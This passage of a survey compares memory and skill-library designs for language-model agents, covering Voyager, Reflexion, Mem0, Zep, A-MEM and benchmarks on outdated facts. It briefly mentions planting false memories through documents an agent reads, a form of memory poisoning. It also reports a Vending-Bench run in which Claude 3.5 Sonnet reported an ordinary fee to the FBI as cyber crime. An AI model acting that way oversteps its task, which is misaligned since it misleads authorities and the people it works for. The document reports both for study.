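Suppose, using invented numbers, that *s* is 10,000 and *b* is 100, and that an answer without preparation takes 500 tokens and costs 5,000 units. With ten questions, preparation cuts the cost per question by 60%, to 2,000 units. With only one question, it raises the cost to 11,000. If all tokens cost the same, preparation would raise the cost even with ten questions, from 500 units per question to 1,100. For someone who pays a flat price per token, the main benefit may be a faster answer.

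The researchers also tried a more realistic task, with 33 changes to two open-source projects. An agent that had studied related changes beforehand needed up to about a third fewer tokens when its budget was small, but did worse than the ordinary agent when the budget was large. They scored only whether the agent edited the right files, not whether its code worked. None of these experiments followed a user over months or measured whether the background agent kept its notes accurate, the problem Letta had set out to solve.

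The extra model calls can be expensive, too, as Letta's energy use in the comparison by Omri and colleagues showed.

In October 2025, Letta replaced the original loop. Newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already trained to call tools in sequence and to stop by themselves, so the company dropped heartbeat requests and the special command for sending messages. It reported much better performance with those models. Letta kept the memory commands, and its guide to the current design, *Agent memory & architecture*, lists tools for replacing a line of notes, rewriting a whole block, searching old conversations and saving text to the archive. By March 2026, Letta had also added memory backed by git, the version-control system programmers use to track changes to files.

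## Voyager: storing working programs as skills

Xiao complained that Auto-GPT could not save a successful sequence of steps and run it again. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), published that May, describes an agent that could. The agent used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players explore, gather materials and craft better tools. GPT-4 played by writing short JavaScript programs, and whenever one worked, the software added it to a library of skills.

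### From a task to a stored program

1. Propose a task. GPT-4 receives the player's inventory and surroundings, lists of finished and failed tasks, and the overall goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible". It replies with one short task, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.
2. Fetch skills. GPT-3.5 writes a general suggestion for solving the task. The software combines it with feedback from the game and uses vector search to find the five closest skills in the library.
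3. Write a program. GPT-4 receives those skills and a set of ready-made functions for basic actions, such as mining a block or crafting an item, and writes a new function.
4. Run it. Game messages and program errors go into the next prompt. One message read "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". Another time, an error showed that the game has no acacia axe, so GPT-4 switched to a wooden one.
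5. Check the result. A separate GPT-4 call compares the task with the player's state and either accepts the result or explains what is missing. If the task was to kill a zombie, for example, rotten flesh in the inventory counts as success.
6. Store the program or move on. When the check succeeds, GPT-3.5 describes the program in up to six sentences, and the software files the program under the embedding of that description. After four failed rounds, GPT-4 proposes another task and may return to the failed one later.

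In 309 tests of the search, the right skill came first 80% of the time and was among the top five 96.5% of the time.

### A skill that calls another skill

One of the stored programs, `smeltFiveRawIron`, turns raw iron into ingots. If there is no furnace in the inventory, it calls `craftFurnace`, an earlier skill from the library. It then places the furnace in an empty space next to the player and smelts five pieces of iron with coal. GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to make a furnace, and a later program that needs ingots can call `smeltFiveRawIron` in a single line.

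The stored programs are less reliable than this suggests. `smeltFiveRawIron` never checks that the player has any coal or raw iron, although GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to check for required items. Another skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, has a bug. If the player has no logs, it calls `mineWoodLog` to get one but doesn't check the inventory again, so it still has no type of wood to work with and the crafting step fails. The program works if the player already has a log, which was presumably the case when GPT-4 approved it. Any later skill that calls it inherits the bug, a risk Sumers and colleagues had warned about.

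### Voyager against ReAct, Reflexion and Auto-GPT

Wang and colleagues adapted three other designs to Minecraft. ReAct has a model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and Reflexion adds written lessons from failures. For Auto-GPT, they rebuilt its method of splitting a goal into smaller ones. They told all three to explore and collect as many items as possible, and none had Voyager's library or its way of proposing tasks. The table gives the number of different items collected in each of three runs of 160 rounds, and the average number of rounds before the first tool of each kind.

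| Agent | Items in each run | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 4, 4, 2 | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | 5, 5, 5 | never | never | never | never |
| Auto-GPT | 11, 22, 25 | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 63, 58, 67 | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |

Voyager also travelled 2.3 times as far as the other agents, which often stayed in one area.

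The paper reports that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than Auto-GPT, based on averages of 6 and 92 rounds. One slow run probably inflates Auto-GPT's averages. Its three runs took an average of 135 rounds to reach iron tools, with a standard deviation of 103. A spread that large is possible only if at least one run went past the 160-round limit, and the item list for Auto-GPT's first run contains no tools. The other two runs may have reached iron tools after 60 to 75 rounds, which would make Voyager three or four times as fast.

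The comparison also counts rounds rather than calls to GPT-4. In each round, Voyager called GPT-4 once to write the program and once to check the result, while Auto-GPT had no such check.

### What the library added

Without its library, Voyager reached the first three kinds of tool almost as quickly, so most of its early lead came from other parts of the design. Choosing tasks at random cut the number of items it found by 93%, because some tasks came up before the player could do them. Removing the check for success cut the number by 73%. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4 chose the tasks and checked the results in both versions. The GPT-3.5 version therefore found about 11 items.

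The skill library mattered more later on. Without it, the number of new items levelled off toward the end of the 160 rounds. Only the full version of Voyager made a diamond tool in that time, and it did so in one of three runs.

Wang and colleagues then emptied the player's inventory, moved the player to a new world and set four new tasks. Each task allowed three attempts of up to 50 rounds each. They also gave Voyager's library to Auto-GPT. The table shows the average number of rounds and, where some attempts failed, how many succeeded.

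| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT | failed | failed | failed | failed | 0 |
| Auto-GPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | failed | 30 (2 of 3) | 4 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 | 11 |
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 | 12 |

The library cut the number of rounds Voyager needed by 22% to 47% but added only one success. With the library, Auto-GPT went from no successes to four. This suggests that another agent can use the programs, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). Even then, Auto-GPT did much worse than Voyager did without the library.

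Voyager faced new tasks in a new world, but under the same game rules. One stored skill fills a bucket with water, which is close to filling one with lava, and Voyager had already made a diamond sword in an earlier run. The experiment shows that skills carry over to another map of the same game, but it did not test a different game.

### What Voyager had from the start

Voyager started with a lot of help, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a "lifelong learning agent" that makes discoveries without human intervention. Ready-made functions handled walking, digging and fighting. To kill a creature, for example, GPT-4 only had to write `killMob` and the creature's name. If the player died, it respawned nearby with its inventory intact.

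Voyager also worked without images. The software listed nearby blocks and creatures as text because the version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text. The original prompt told GPT-4 not to propose building, placing, planting or trading tasks, because they could not be verified from text. When the researchers wanted Voyager to build a house, people had to look at the result and describe what was wrong. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension, adds images.

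GPT-4 knew a good deal about Minecraft from its training. *Lomekwi* (2026), a study of how agents discover tools, uses rotten flesh to show why this matters. To get some, a player has to come across a zombie, realise that zombies drop rotten flesh, and kill it. GPT-4 already knew that zombies drop it, which a new player would have to discover. But GPT-4 also sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game.

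So GPT-4 already knew about most of the items that Voyager obtained for the first time. Voyager found around 60 items in 160 rounds, which is steady progress, but such a short run can't show that the learning would continue without limit. The library made it easier to repeat and combine things GPT-4 could already program. The poor results with GPT-3.5 suggest that the model's own ability still limited how far Voyager could get.

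### Reflexion's written lessons

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) stores lessons in ordinary language instead of programs. After a failed attempt, a model receives a record of what happened and writes a short explanation of the mistake and what to do next time. The software adds this explanation to the prompt for the next attempt. It keeps only the latest one to three lessons so they fit in the context window.

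In one example, GPT-3 had to examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated house described in text. It picked up the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp on it, then went to desk 2 and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. Afterward it wrote that it should go to desk 1, find the lamp and then look for the mug, and its second attempt succeeded. The useful part of that lesson, the lamp's location, helped only because the second attempt took place in the same room, whereas a Voyager skill is meant to work elsewhere too.

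Over 12 rounds of attempts, Reflexion solved 130 of 134 household tasks, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than that of ReAct alone. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. On a similar set called MBPP, the rate fell from 80% to 77%. GPT-4 wrote its own tests for both sets, and about 16% of the programs that passed its tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion also failed to improve at finding products on a simulated shopping site, and Shinn and colleagues stopped that experiment after four attempts.

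### The need for an outside signal

A lesson is useful only if the agent can detect that something went wrong. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% alone and 68% with both tests and reflections. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. Each difference from the 60% baseline is only four problems, but a larger study found the same pattern.

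Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review and revise their answers up to twice. In one version, the software used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model got it right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. These are GPT-4's scores:

| Test | First answer | Revised, stopping at the correct answer | Revised twice without that signal |
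|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

The stopping rule prevents a model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one, and it helps even if the model learns nothing. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the rule. Each question has five options, so a program that guessed twice among the four remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers:

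$$75.8+24.2\times\frac{2}{4}=87.9$$

Random guessing would therefore produce most of the gain.

The objection is strongest against Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, where the software compared each attempt with the correct answer. It is weaker for the programming problems, because running a test gives real information even if GPT-4 wrote the test. Voyager's feedback was better still, because GPT-4 used an inventory supplied by the game to judge whether a task had succeeded. GPT-4 still made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence of a dead spider.

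Models that reason at length before answering haven't clearly removed the problem. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on mathematics problems and found that they mostly confirmed an answer when they reconsidered it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) says it is still contested how reliably models can correct themselves without outside feedback.

### Simple retries and equal budgets

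Even with a good signal, an agent may improve because it can tell when to try again, rather than because it stored a lesson. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared Reflexion and two other elaborate agents with simple retries on HumanEval. Its "warming" method ran GPT-4 up to five times without keeping notes, made the output a little more random with each attempt, and stopped when a program passed the example tests.

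Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion cost over 50% more, and LATS, an agent that searches through many possible programs, cost over 50 times as much. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that it was still an open question whether reflection helps with writing code. They said it might help with harder problems, and the small Rust experiment gives some support for that, since GPT-4 stayed at 60% when it used tests without reflections.

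Skill libraries can have the same problem. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, which are small proved results, for use in later mathematical proofs. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), GPT-4o solved 29.3% of a sample of problems with LEGO-Prover and 23.1% with a simpler method, when both had 50 attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt took about six times as much computing, and with equal computing budgets the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%. The library kept growing, but when the researchers checked 189 successful proofs by GPT-4o mini, they found no stored lemma copied into more than one of them.

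Voyager's programs call one another. The comparison of Voyager with and without its skill library is closer to equal cost, since storing a skill takes only a cheap GPT-3.5 call and an embedding. But none of these studies compared Voyager with an agent that spent the same money on more attempts.

### Skill libraries in 2025 and 2026

Skills are now a standard part of commercial agents, but people write most of them. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes the common format, a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and optional scripts. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions when it needs them. Some of Voyager's successors in Minecraft also use hand-written skills. One such successor, ODYSSEY, has 183 of these skills, according to *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026).

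Good instructions from people help a lot. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software. Human-selected skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, perhaps because the models' training already covers mathematics better. The average gain is probably larger than it would be in ordinary work, because the benchmark excluded tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

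Agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task did worse than agents with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.3 points for GPT-5.5. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes it followed instructions that were wrong but stated with confidence. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task. Voyager stored a program only after it had worked in the game, which may be why its library helped. *SkillAxe* (2026) also suggests that checking helps, since one round of evaluation and revision closed 47 to 67% of the gap between skills written by models and those written by people.

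Some agents learn useful skills from experience. *Homer* (2026), a system for answering questions about long videos, built a skill library from its successes and failures and raised its accuracy from 27.4% to 30.6%. But such skills don't always help when conditions change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of developing skills on simulated trading tasks. All five beat an agent without memory on new tasks similar to the old ones, but three did worse than that agent when the market information or the opponents changed. None of the five reliably replaced rules that were no longer true.

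Large libraries are also harder to search than Voyager's was. *SkillRet* (2026) tested search on 16,129 public skills and found the problem "far from solved". In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the benefit of skills almost disappeared in the hardest setting, where agents had to find them in a large collection. But retrieving skills and adapting them to the task raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks.

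Deleting skills can help too. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to improve machine-learning programs over 50 or 100 scored attempts. Removing any skill the agent had not used for five consecutive attempts improved results by 4.1% on average. Keeping a short, expandable record of every attempt improved them by 8.6%. The strongest model, GPT-6 Sol, picked about one skill for every two attempts, while the much weaker gpt-oss-120b picked six or seven per attempt. All the agents had a skill library, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-6 Sol would have done without one.

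## Memory services for chatbots and the tests used to judge them

A chatbot mostly stores facts about its user, and these can go out of date as the user moves, changes jobs or develops new tastes. The programs in Voyager's library, by comparison, keep working as long as Minecraft's rules stay the same. By 2025, developers could buy or download ready-made software to manage a chatbot's memory. Two of the best-known products come from the companies Mem0 and Zep, and academic researchers built a third system, A-MEM.

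### One move to Lyon in three systems

Suppose Maya told the restaurant assistant on 3 March that she lives in Paris. On 10 June she writes, "I moved to Lyon on Saturday."

Mem0 (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) keeps a list of short facts. A language model receives each new exchange, together with a summary of the conversation and the ten previous messages, and extracts anything worth keeping, in this case "Maya moved to Lyon". Vector search then finds the ten most similar facts in the store, and the model chooses whether to add, update, delete or do nothing. It should delete facts that the new information contradicts, so it should remove "Maya lives in Paris" and add the line about Lyon. If the search misses the Paris line, or the model overlooks the conflict, both lines stay. If the deletion succeeds, the assistant can no longer look up where Maya lived in April. A second version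 of Mem0 stores facts in a graph and marks contradicted facts as invalid instead of removing them.

Zep always uses a graph. According to Zep's *Context Graph overview*, each fact consists of two entities and the relationship between them, such as Maya, "lives in" and Paris. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which presents a rival system, lists four timestamps that Zep keeps for each relationship, two for the period when the fact was true and two for the period when the database treated it as current.

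| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked as outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya lives in Paris | unknown | 6 June | 3 March | 10 June |
| Maya lives in Lyon | 6 June | | 10 June | |

With these dates, a developer can also see that the assistant suggested a restaurant in Paris on 8 June because Maya had already moved but hadn't mentioned it yet.

A-MEM copies the Zettelkasten, a card index in which small notes refer to one another. Each note has a description, keywords, tags and links, and a new note can lead the model to revise older ones (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The released code makes two model calls for each new memory (*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, 2026). In the first call, the model describes the new note. In the second, it receives the existing notes with the highest similarity scores (*A-MEM*, 2025) and decides which to link and whether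 to change their descriptions and tags. The model might change the description of the Paris note from "Maya's home" to "Maya's former home". If it doesn't, the store has two conflicting notes about where Maya lives.

ChatGPT's memory is built into the product, and OpenAI's software controls what is saved and when it is added to a prompt. Users can read and delete saved memories. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to draw on earlier chats. Outside developers can't search these memories from their own programs, so Chhikara and colleagues had to copy them by hand to test them.

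### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

LoCoMo, released in 2024, became the usual test for these systems. It has ten conversations, each between two people who discuss their lives over many sessions. Each conversation has about 600 messages, or 26,000 tokens, and about 200 questions. The questions fall into five groups. Those in the first four require finding a fact in a single message, combining facts from several sessions, working out dates or the order of events, or using general knowledge from outside the conversation. Questions in the fifth group can't be answered from the conversation, and the system should decline to answer them. Chhikara and colleagues left that group out because it had no reference answers.

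LongMemEval (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions and much longer histories, about 115,000 tokens in the standard version. It tests extracting information, combining information across sessions, reasoning about time, using updated facts and declining to answer (Fei, Kang and colleagues, *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, 2026). In Zep's own study, GPT-4o did better on this test with Zep than with the full text.

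LoCoMo and LongMemEval are narrower tests of memory than they appear. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that two or fewer earlier sessions were enough to answer 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's. No fact in LongMemEval changes more than twice. Spencer (2026) adds in *Ground Truth First* that such tests have documented errors in their answer keys and that some of their material has leaked into training data.

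Chhikara and colleagues ran the following comparison on LoCoMo with GPT-4o mini. Another language model graded the answers.

| What GPT-4o mini received | Tokens | Correct | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% | 9.9 s |
| Facts from Mem0's graph version | 3,616 | 68.4% | 1.1 s |
| Facts from Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% | 0.7 s |
| Facts from Zep | 3,911 | 66.0% | 1.3 s |
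| Two 256-token pieces found by vector search | 512 | 61.0% | 0.8 s |
| All of ChatGPT's saved memories | 4,437 | 52.9% | 0.5 s |
| Notes from A-MEM | 2,520 | 48.4% | 1.4 s |

Mem0 used about a fifteenth as many tokens as giving the model the whole conversation and answered much faster, but it scored six percentage points lower. ChatGPT scored low largely because it got only 22% of the questions about time right. Most of its saved memories had no dates, even though the researchers had asked it to include them. On questions that could be answered from a single message, it scored 64%, close to Mem0's 67%.

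The comparison put plain vector search at an unnecessary disadvantage. The researchers never retrieved more than two pieces because, they said, three would cover the whole conversation. That is roughly true of their largest pieces, which had 8,192 tokens, but Mem0 used enough tokens to fit nearly seven of the 256-token pieces. Retrieving two pieces instead of one had already raised the score from 50% to 61%, so retrieving a few more would probably have closed much of the gap.

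### Three companies and their scores

*Mem0*, whose five authors all work for the company of the same name, gave Zep a score of 66% on the test's ten conversations. Zep objected in a May 2025 blog post, arguing that Mem0 had set up Zep's service wrongly, for example by registering both speakers in a conversation as the user. Zep reported a score of 84% on the same conversations. One of Mem0's founders replied that Zep had counted correct answers to the unanswerable questions without including those questions in the total, and that the correct score was 58%. Zep then lowered its own figure to about 75%.

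Letta joined in that August with the benchmarking post mentioned in the section on MemGPT. Letta stored the conversations as ordinary files and gave a GPT-4o mini agent tools for searching them. The agent scored 74.0%, higher than either version of Mem0.

Each company sells memory software or agents that use it, and each published a result in which its own product did best. How the companies set up one another's products changed the scores by more than most of the differences they claimed to have found. Simple methods did well across the published results. Letta's score using files and Zep's revised score were only one or two points above what GPT-4o mini achieved by reading the whole conversation. LoCoMo's conversations fit easily into the model's context window, so it has the same weakness as MemGPT's recall test.

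### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, ran the same tests on 12 memory systems, plain vector search, and a method that puts the whole history in the prompt. Zep did best on LongMemEval, and MemOS gave the most exact answers on LoCoMo. On a series of database tasks, putting the whole history in the prompt produced the most exact matches, while MemoChat, which keeps notes by topic, completed the most tasks. Two of the researchers work at MemTensor, which makes MemOS, so the result for Zep is more persuasive than the result for MemOS.

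In the study, LongMemEval's questions about updated facts are the most similar to the case of Maya's move. The study counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected wording, which partly explains the low scores. The times include both building the memory store and answering, and are averaged over the questions in LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

| System | What it stores | Correct on updated facts | Time per question |
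|---|---|---|---|
| Zep | Graph of dated facts | 44.4% | 155.1 s |
| Cognee | Graph of facts | 37.8% | 116.5 s |
| MemoryOS | Short-, medium- and long-term layers | 35.6% | 28.6 s |
| MemTree | Tree of summaries | 31.1% | 15.9 s |
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 26.7% | 17.9 s |
| Mem0 | List of facts | 15.6% | 35.9 s |
| LightMem | Dated log of compressed text | 15.6% | 3.7 s |

The whole history and plain vector search each scored 20.0%. Dates and links therefore seem to help when facts change, although Zep's method is slow. However, every score in this column is a multiple of 1/45, which suggests that the test had only 45 questions and that Zep answered three more correctly than Cognee.

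Zhou and colleagues also changed one part of a system at a time. LightMem did best when it stored the user's messages word for word. When it stored a summary of each session instead, its exact-match score on LoCoMo fell from 24.2% to 8.5%, and its score on LongMemEval fell from 26.0% to 11.7%. Summaries lose details here as they do in compaction, which may be why plain files did so well for Letta.

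Better-written memories can reduce the loss. Fei and colleagues at Tencent trained a small model only to write memories, judging the memories by whether another model could later answer questions from them. The small model averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 54.6% for Claude Opus 5. The lead means little, because Tencent was testing its own model and used only a fifth of each benchmark. But the small model matched a much larger general one, which suggests that developers can train memory writing as a separate skill.

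### The same evidence among more sessions

A memory store grows as people use it, and most of its contents are irrelevant to any given question. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, measured the effect of this growth by keeping the sessions that contained the answer and adding up to 400 irrelevant ones. They counted an agent as successful if it answered correctly after searching its memory at most twice.

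With HippoRAG, which links extracted facts in a graph, the success rates of three sizes of Qwen3 fell by 16 to 20 percentage points as the number of irrelevant sessions grew. The evidence was still in the store, but the agents were less likely to find it or use it correctly. LiCoMemory, which arranges memories in a hierarchy, was less affected. Its success rate stayed near 80% with the two larger models, but was only about 53% with the smallest, even before the irrelevant sessions were added.

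Mem0 failed in two ways at the largest size. In 86% of cases, the smallest model stopped within two searches and gave a wrong answer. The larger models exceeded the search limit in about 80% of cases. Shao and colleagues let those searches continue, so some that counted as failures may have ended in a correct answer. Someone who doesn't mind waiting could reasonably judge Mem0 less harshly.

Older evidence is also harder to find. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the answer score for plain vector search on LoCoMo fell from 37.1 to 7.4 as the distance between the evidence and the end of the conversation increased. The scores for Cognee, MemOS and MemoryOS fell much less.

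### Facts that stop being true

Maya's message about Lyon is an easy case because she states the change outright. It would be harder if she only mentioned that she now takes the Lyon metro to work. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases in which a later remark implies, without stating, that a stored fact is no longer true. The best model tested got 55.2% right.

Ordinary tests don't reveal how often a system relies on outdated facts, because they only check whether the right information appears in the answer. Uddin and colleagues built a test called Memora that also deducts points for information that should no longer appear. Let *P* be the share of required facts in an answer, *F* the share of outdated facts it correctly leaves out, and λ the number of outdated facts on the grader's list divided by the total number of facts on it. Then

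$$\text{score}=\max\bigl(0,\;P-\lambda(1-F)\bigr)$$

Suppose Maya asks for dinner ideas near home. The grader checks the answer for three current facts (Lyon, her budget and her love of Thai food) and one outdated fact, Paris. If the answer uses all three current facts but also suggests a restaurant in Paris, an ordinary test gives it full marks, while Memora gives it 1 − ¼ × 1 = 0.75.

The test simulates ten people who talk to an assistant for a week, a month or three months, with nearly 2,000 sessions each in the longest version. Uddin and colleagues ran six memory systems on it, all with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. On average, the systems lost about 12% of their points because of outdated facts in the one-week version and 29% in the three-month version. On simple recall questions, Mem0's score fell from 40 to 20 out of 100, and A-MEM's fell from 72 to 41.

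The systems still recalled more than models given as much of the conversation as fit in their windows. But they did no better on average at making recommendations, where relying on an old preference can easily produce a bad answer. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 failed recommendations from the best system and traced 16 to outdated memories. One simulated user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary novels, but the system suggested a historical biography. All the conversations are artificial, and real people probably change their minds less tidily.

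Users may also ask a chatbot to forget something that is still true. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests this with two versions of each conversation, one with a request to forget and one as a control. Without the control, a system that never saved a fact would score well at forgetting it. The test also measures whether other memories survive, whether the system can learn the fact again, and whether an attacker can still extract it.

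### When no memory is better

An agent with an outdated memory can do worse than one with no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) set up a series of tasks in which an agent had to choose the right tool and could store which tool had worked before. Partway through, they reversed the hidden rule that determined the right tool. While the rule was reversed, an agent that only ever added to its memory succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. The results were almost the same when the tasks involved real files.

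The agent without memory had to guess and was sometimes right, while the agent with memory kept choosing the tool that had worked before the reversal. Better search would not have helped, since the old record was on topic. Replacing old records with newer ones didn't help either, because this agent stored only successes, and the old tool no longer produced any while the agent rarely tried another.

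Whether memory hurts depends on how often this happens. If the agent retrieves an outdated record with probability *p* and follows it with probability *q*, it loses *pq* in accuracy. If the records that are still correct add *b*, memory does more harm than good when

$$pq>b$$

In a hypothetical example, an agent that retrieves the outdated record 60% of the time and follows it half of those times loses 30 points. If its other memories add 20 points, it would score 10 points higher with an empty store. The same memory was useful before the reversal because *p* was zero then.

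The agents in these experiments were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models. A language model might notice the dates on two conflicting records, or try something else after a few failures. The figures show how memory can hurt, but not how often it hurts a chatbot. The same researchers also gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a list of facts, some of which replaced earlier ones. It answered 58% of the questions correctly when the old facts stayed in the store and 89% when the software replaced them.

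Their own remedy, TEPA, files each record under a key, such as "Maya's home city", and moves it to an archive when enough new evidence contradicts it. This raised the success rate after the reversal to 95%. In a test with changing user preferences, however, an agent that used TEPA did about as well overall as one with no memory. TEPA also depends on each record having a clear key. When a question required chaining several facts together, the score dropped to 4%.

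Stored lessons can become unreliable, as stored facts can. Zhang reports in *Useful memories become faulty* that after GPT-5.4 had repeatedly rewritten its notes on correct solutions to visual puzzles, it failed 54% of the puzzles it had previously solved without memory.

### Seven records from one claim

Some systems save a new memory after every conversation, even if the conversation only repeated something from the store. One claim can then turn into several records that look like independent evidence. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, tested this with 190 questions in four memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. They began by storing a wrong answer to each question, and then tried three procedures:

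1. Leave the wrong answer in the store.
2. Retrieve it six times without saving anything.
3. Retrieve it six times and save a reworded copy each time.

In every case they then added a verified correction, ran 30 more searches without saving anything, and asked the question. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 98% of the questions correctly with the first two procedures, but only 64% to 68% with the third, depending on the memory system. The original and its six copies took up most of the search results and sometimes pushed the correction out. Retrieval alone did not lower accuracy, so the drop came from saving the copies. The effect also lasted, since the copies were almost as prominent after the 30 searches as before.

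The researchers planted the wrong answers and made the copies on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Outsiders can also plant false memories, for instance by putting false statements in a document that an agent will read and save.

A system can limit the damage by recording where each memory came from. Li and colleagues grouped records that descended from the same source, allowed only one from each group into the prompt, and excluded old claims that a verified correction had replaced. They also told the model to rely on verified facts. Across the four systems, these measures raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0%. But when the correction was missing or unreliable, the same measures lowered accuracy from 38% to 21%, because they removed useful context without supplying anything better.

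## Older and newer models given the same folder for notes

Mem0 and Zep process new text the same way whichever model later answers the questions. Other researchers have given several models the same store and let each one decide what to write in it and when to read it. A model that predicts its needs poorly can fill the store with useless notes, or write useful ones and never read them.

### Three kinds of memory for a vending machine

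In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, who founded the test-building company Andon Labs, had nine language models each run a simulated vending machine. Each model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and tells a second agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

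Most runs used about 25 million tokens, but the prompt held only the latest 30,000 tokens of history. For anything older, the model had a scratchpad, a vector database, and a key-value store, which files each note under a name. The table shows what each business was worth at the end (counting cash and unsold stock) and two averages in simulated days.

| Who ran the machine | Average worth | Worst run | Days until sales stopped | Days until the 30,000 tokens were full |
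|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| One person | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
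| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Two models did better on average than the one person who tried the task, who spent five hours on it. GPT-4o usually ended with less money than it started with, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a run in which it sold nothing.

The failures usually began when the model misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. The supplier's email gave an expected date, and on that morning the model told the second agent to fill the machine, although the goods would not arrive until later in the day. The second agent reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the models often turned to unrelated actions instead. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cyber crime. Notes could have helped only if the model had first worked out when goods arrive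 and written that down.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long summaries on the scratchpad every day but never read them back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the writing itself may have helped it reason, which the Blicket experiment also left open. The human tester instead used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which were sure to be needed again.

### Whether a full history caused the failures

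Backlund and Petersson tested whether more memory would help by running GPT-4o mini with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of history. It did worse with the larger amounts. But each setting had only five runs, and just two made a profit at 30,000 tokens, so a single lucky run could change how the settings rank.

They also compared the last two columns of the table. If models broke down because their history had filled up, the two numbers would rise and fall together. The correlation was only 0.167, so they concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns.

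That figure depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro. The model's average and worst results are identical, down to the number of items sold, which suggests that only one run counted. Without that model, the correlation across the other eight is 0.81. A model that sends many messages per simulated day will both fill its history and use up its 2,000 messages in fewer days, so the two numbers would tend to move together even if a full history didn't cause breakdowns.

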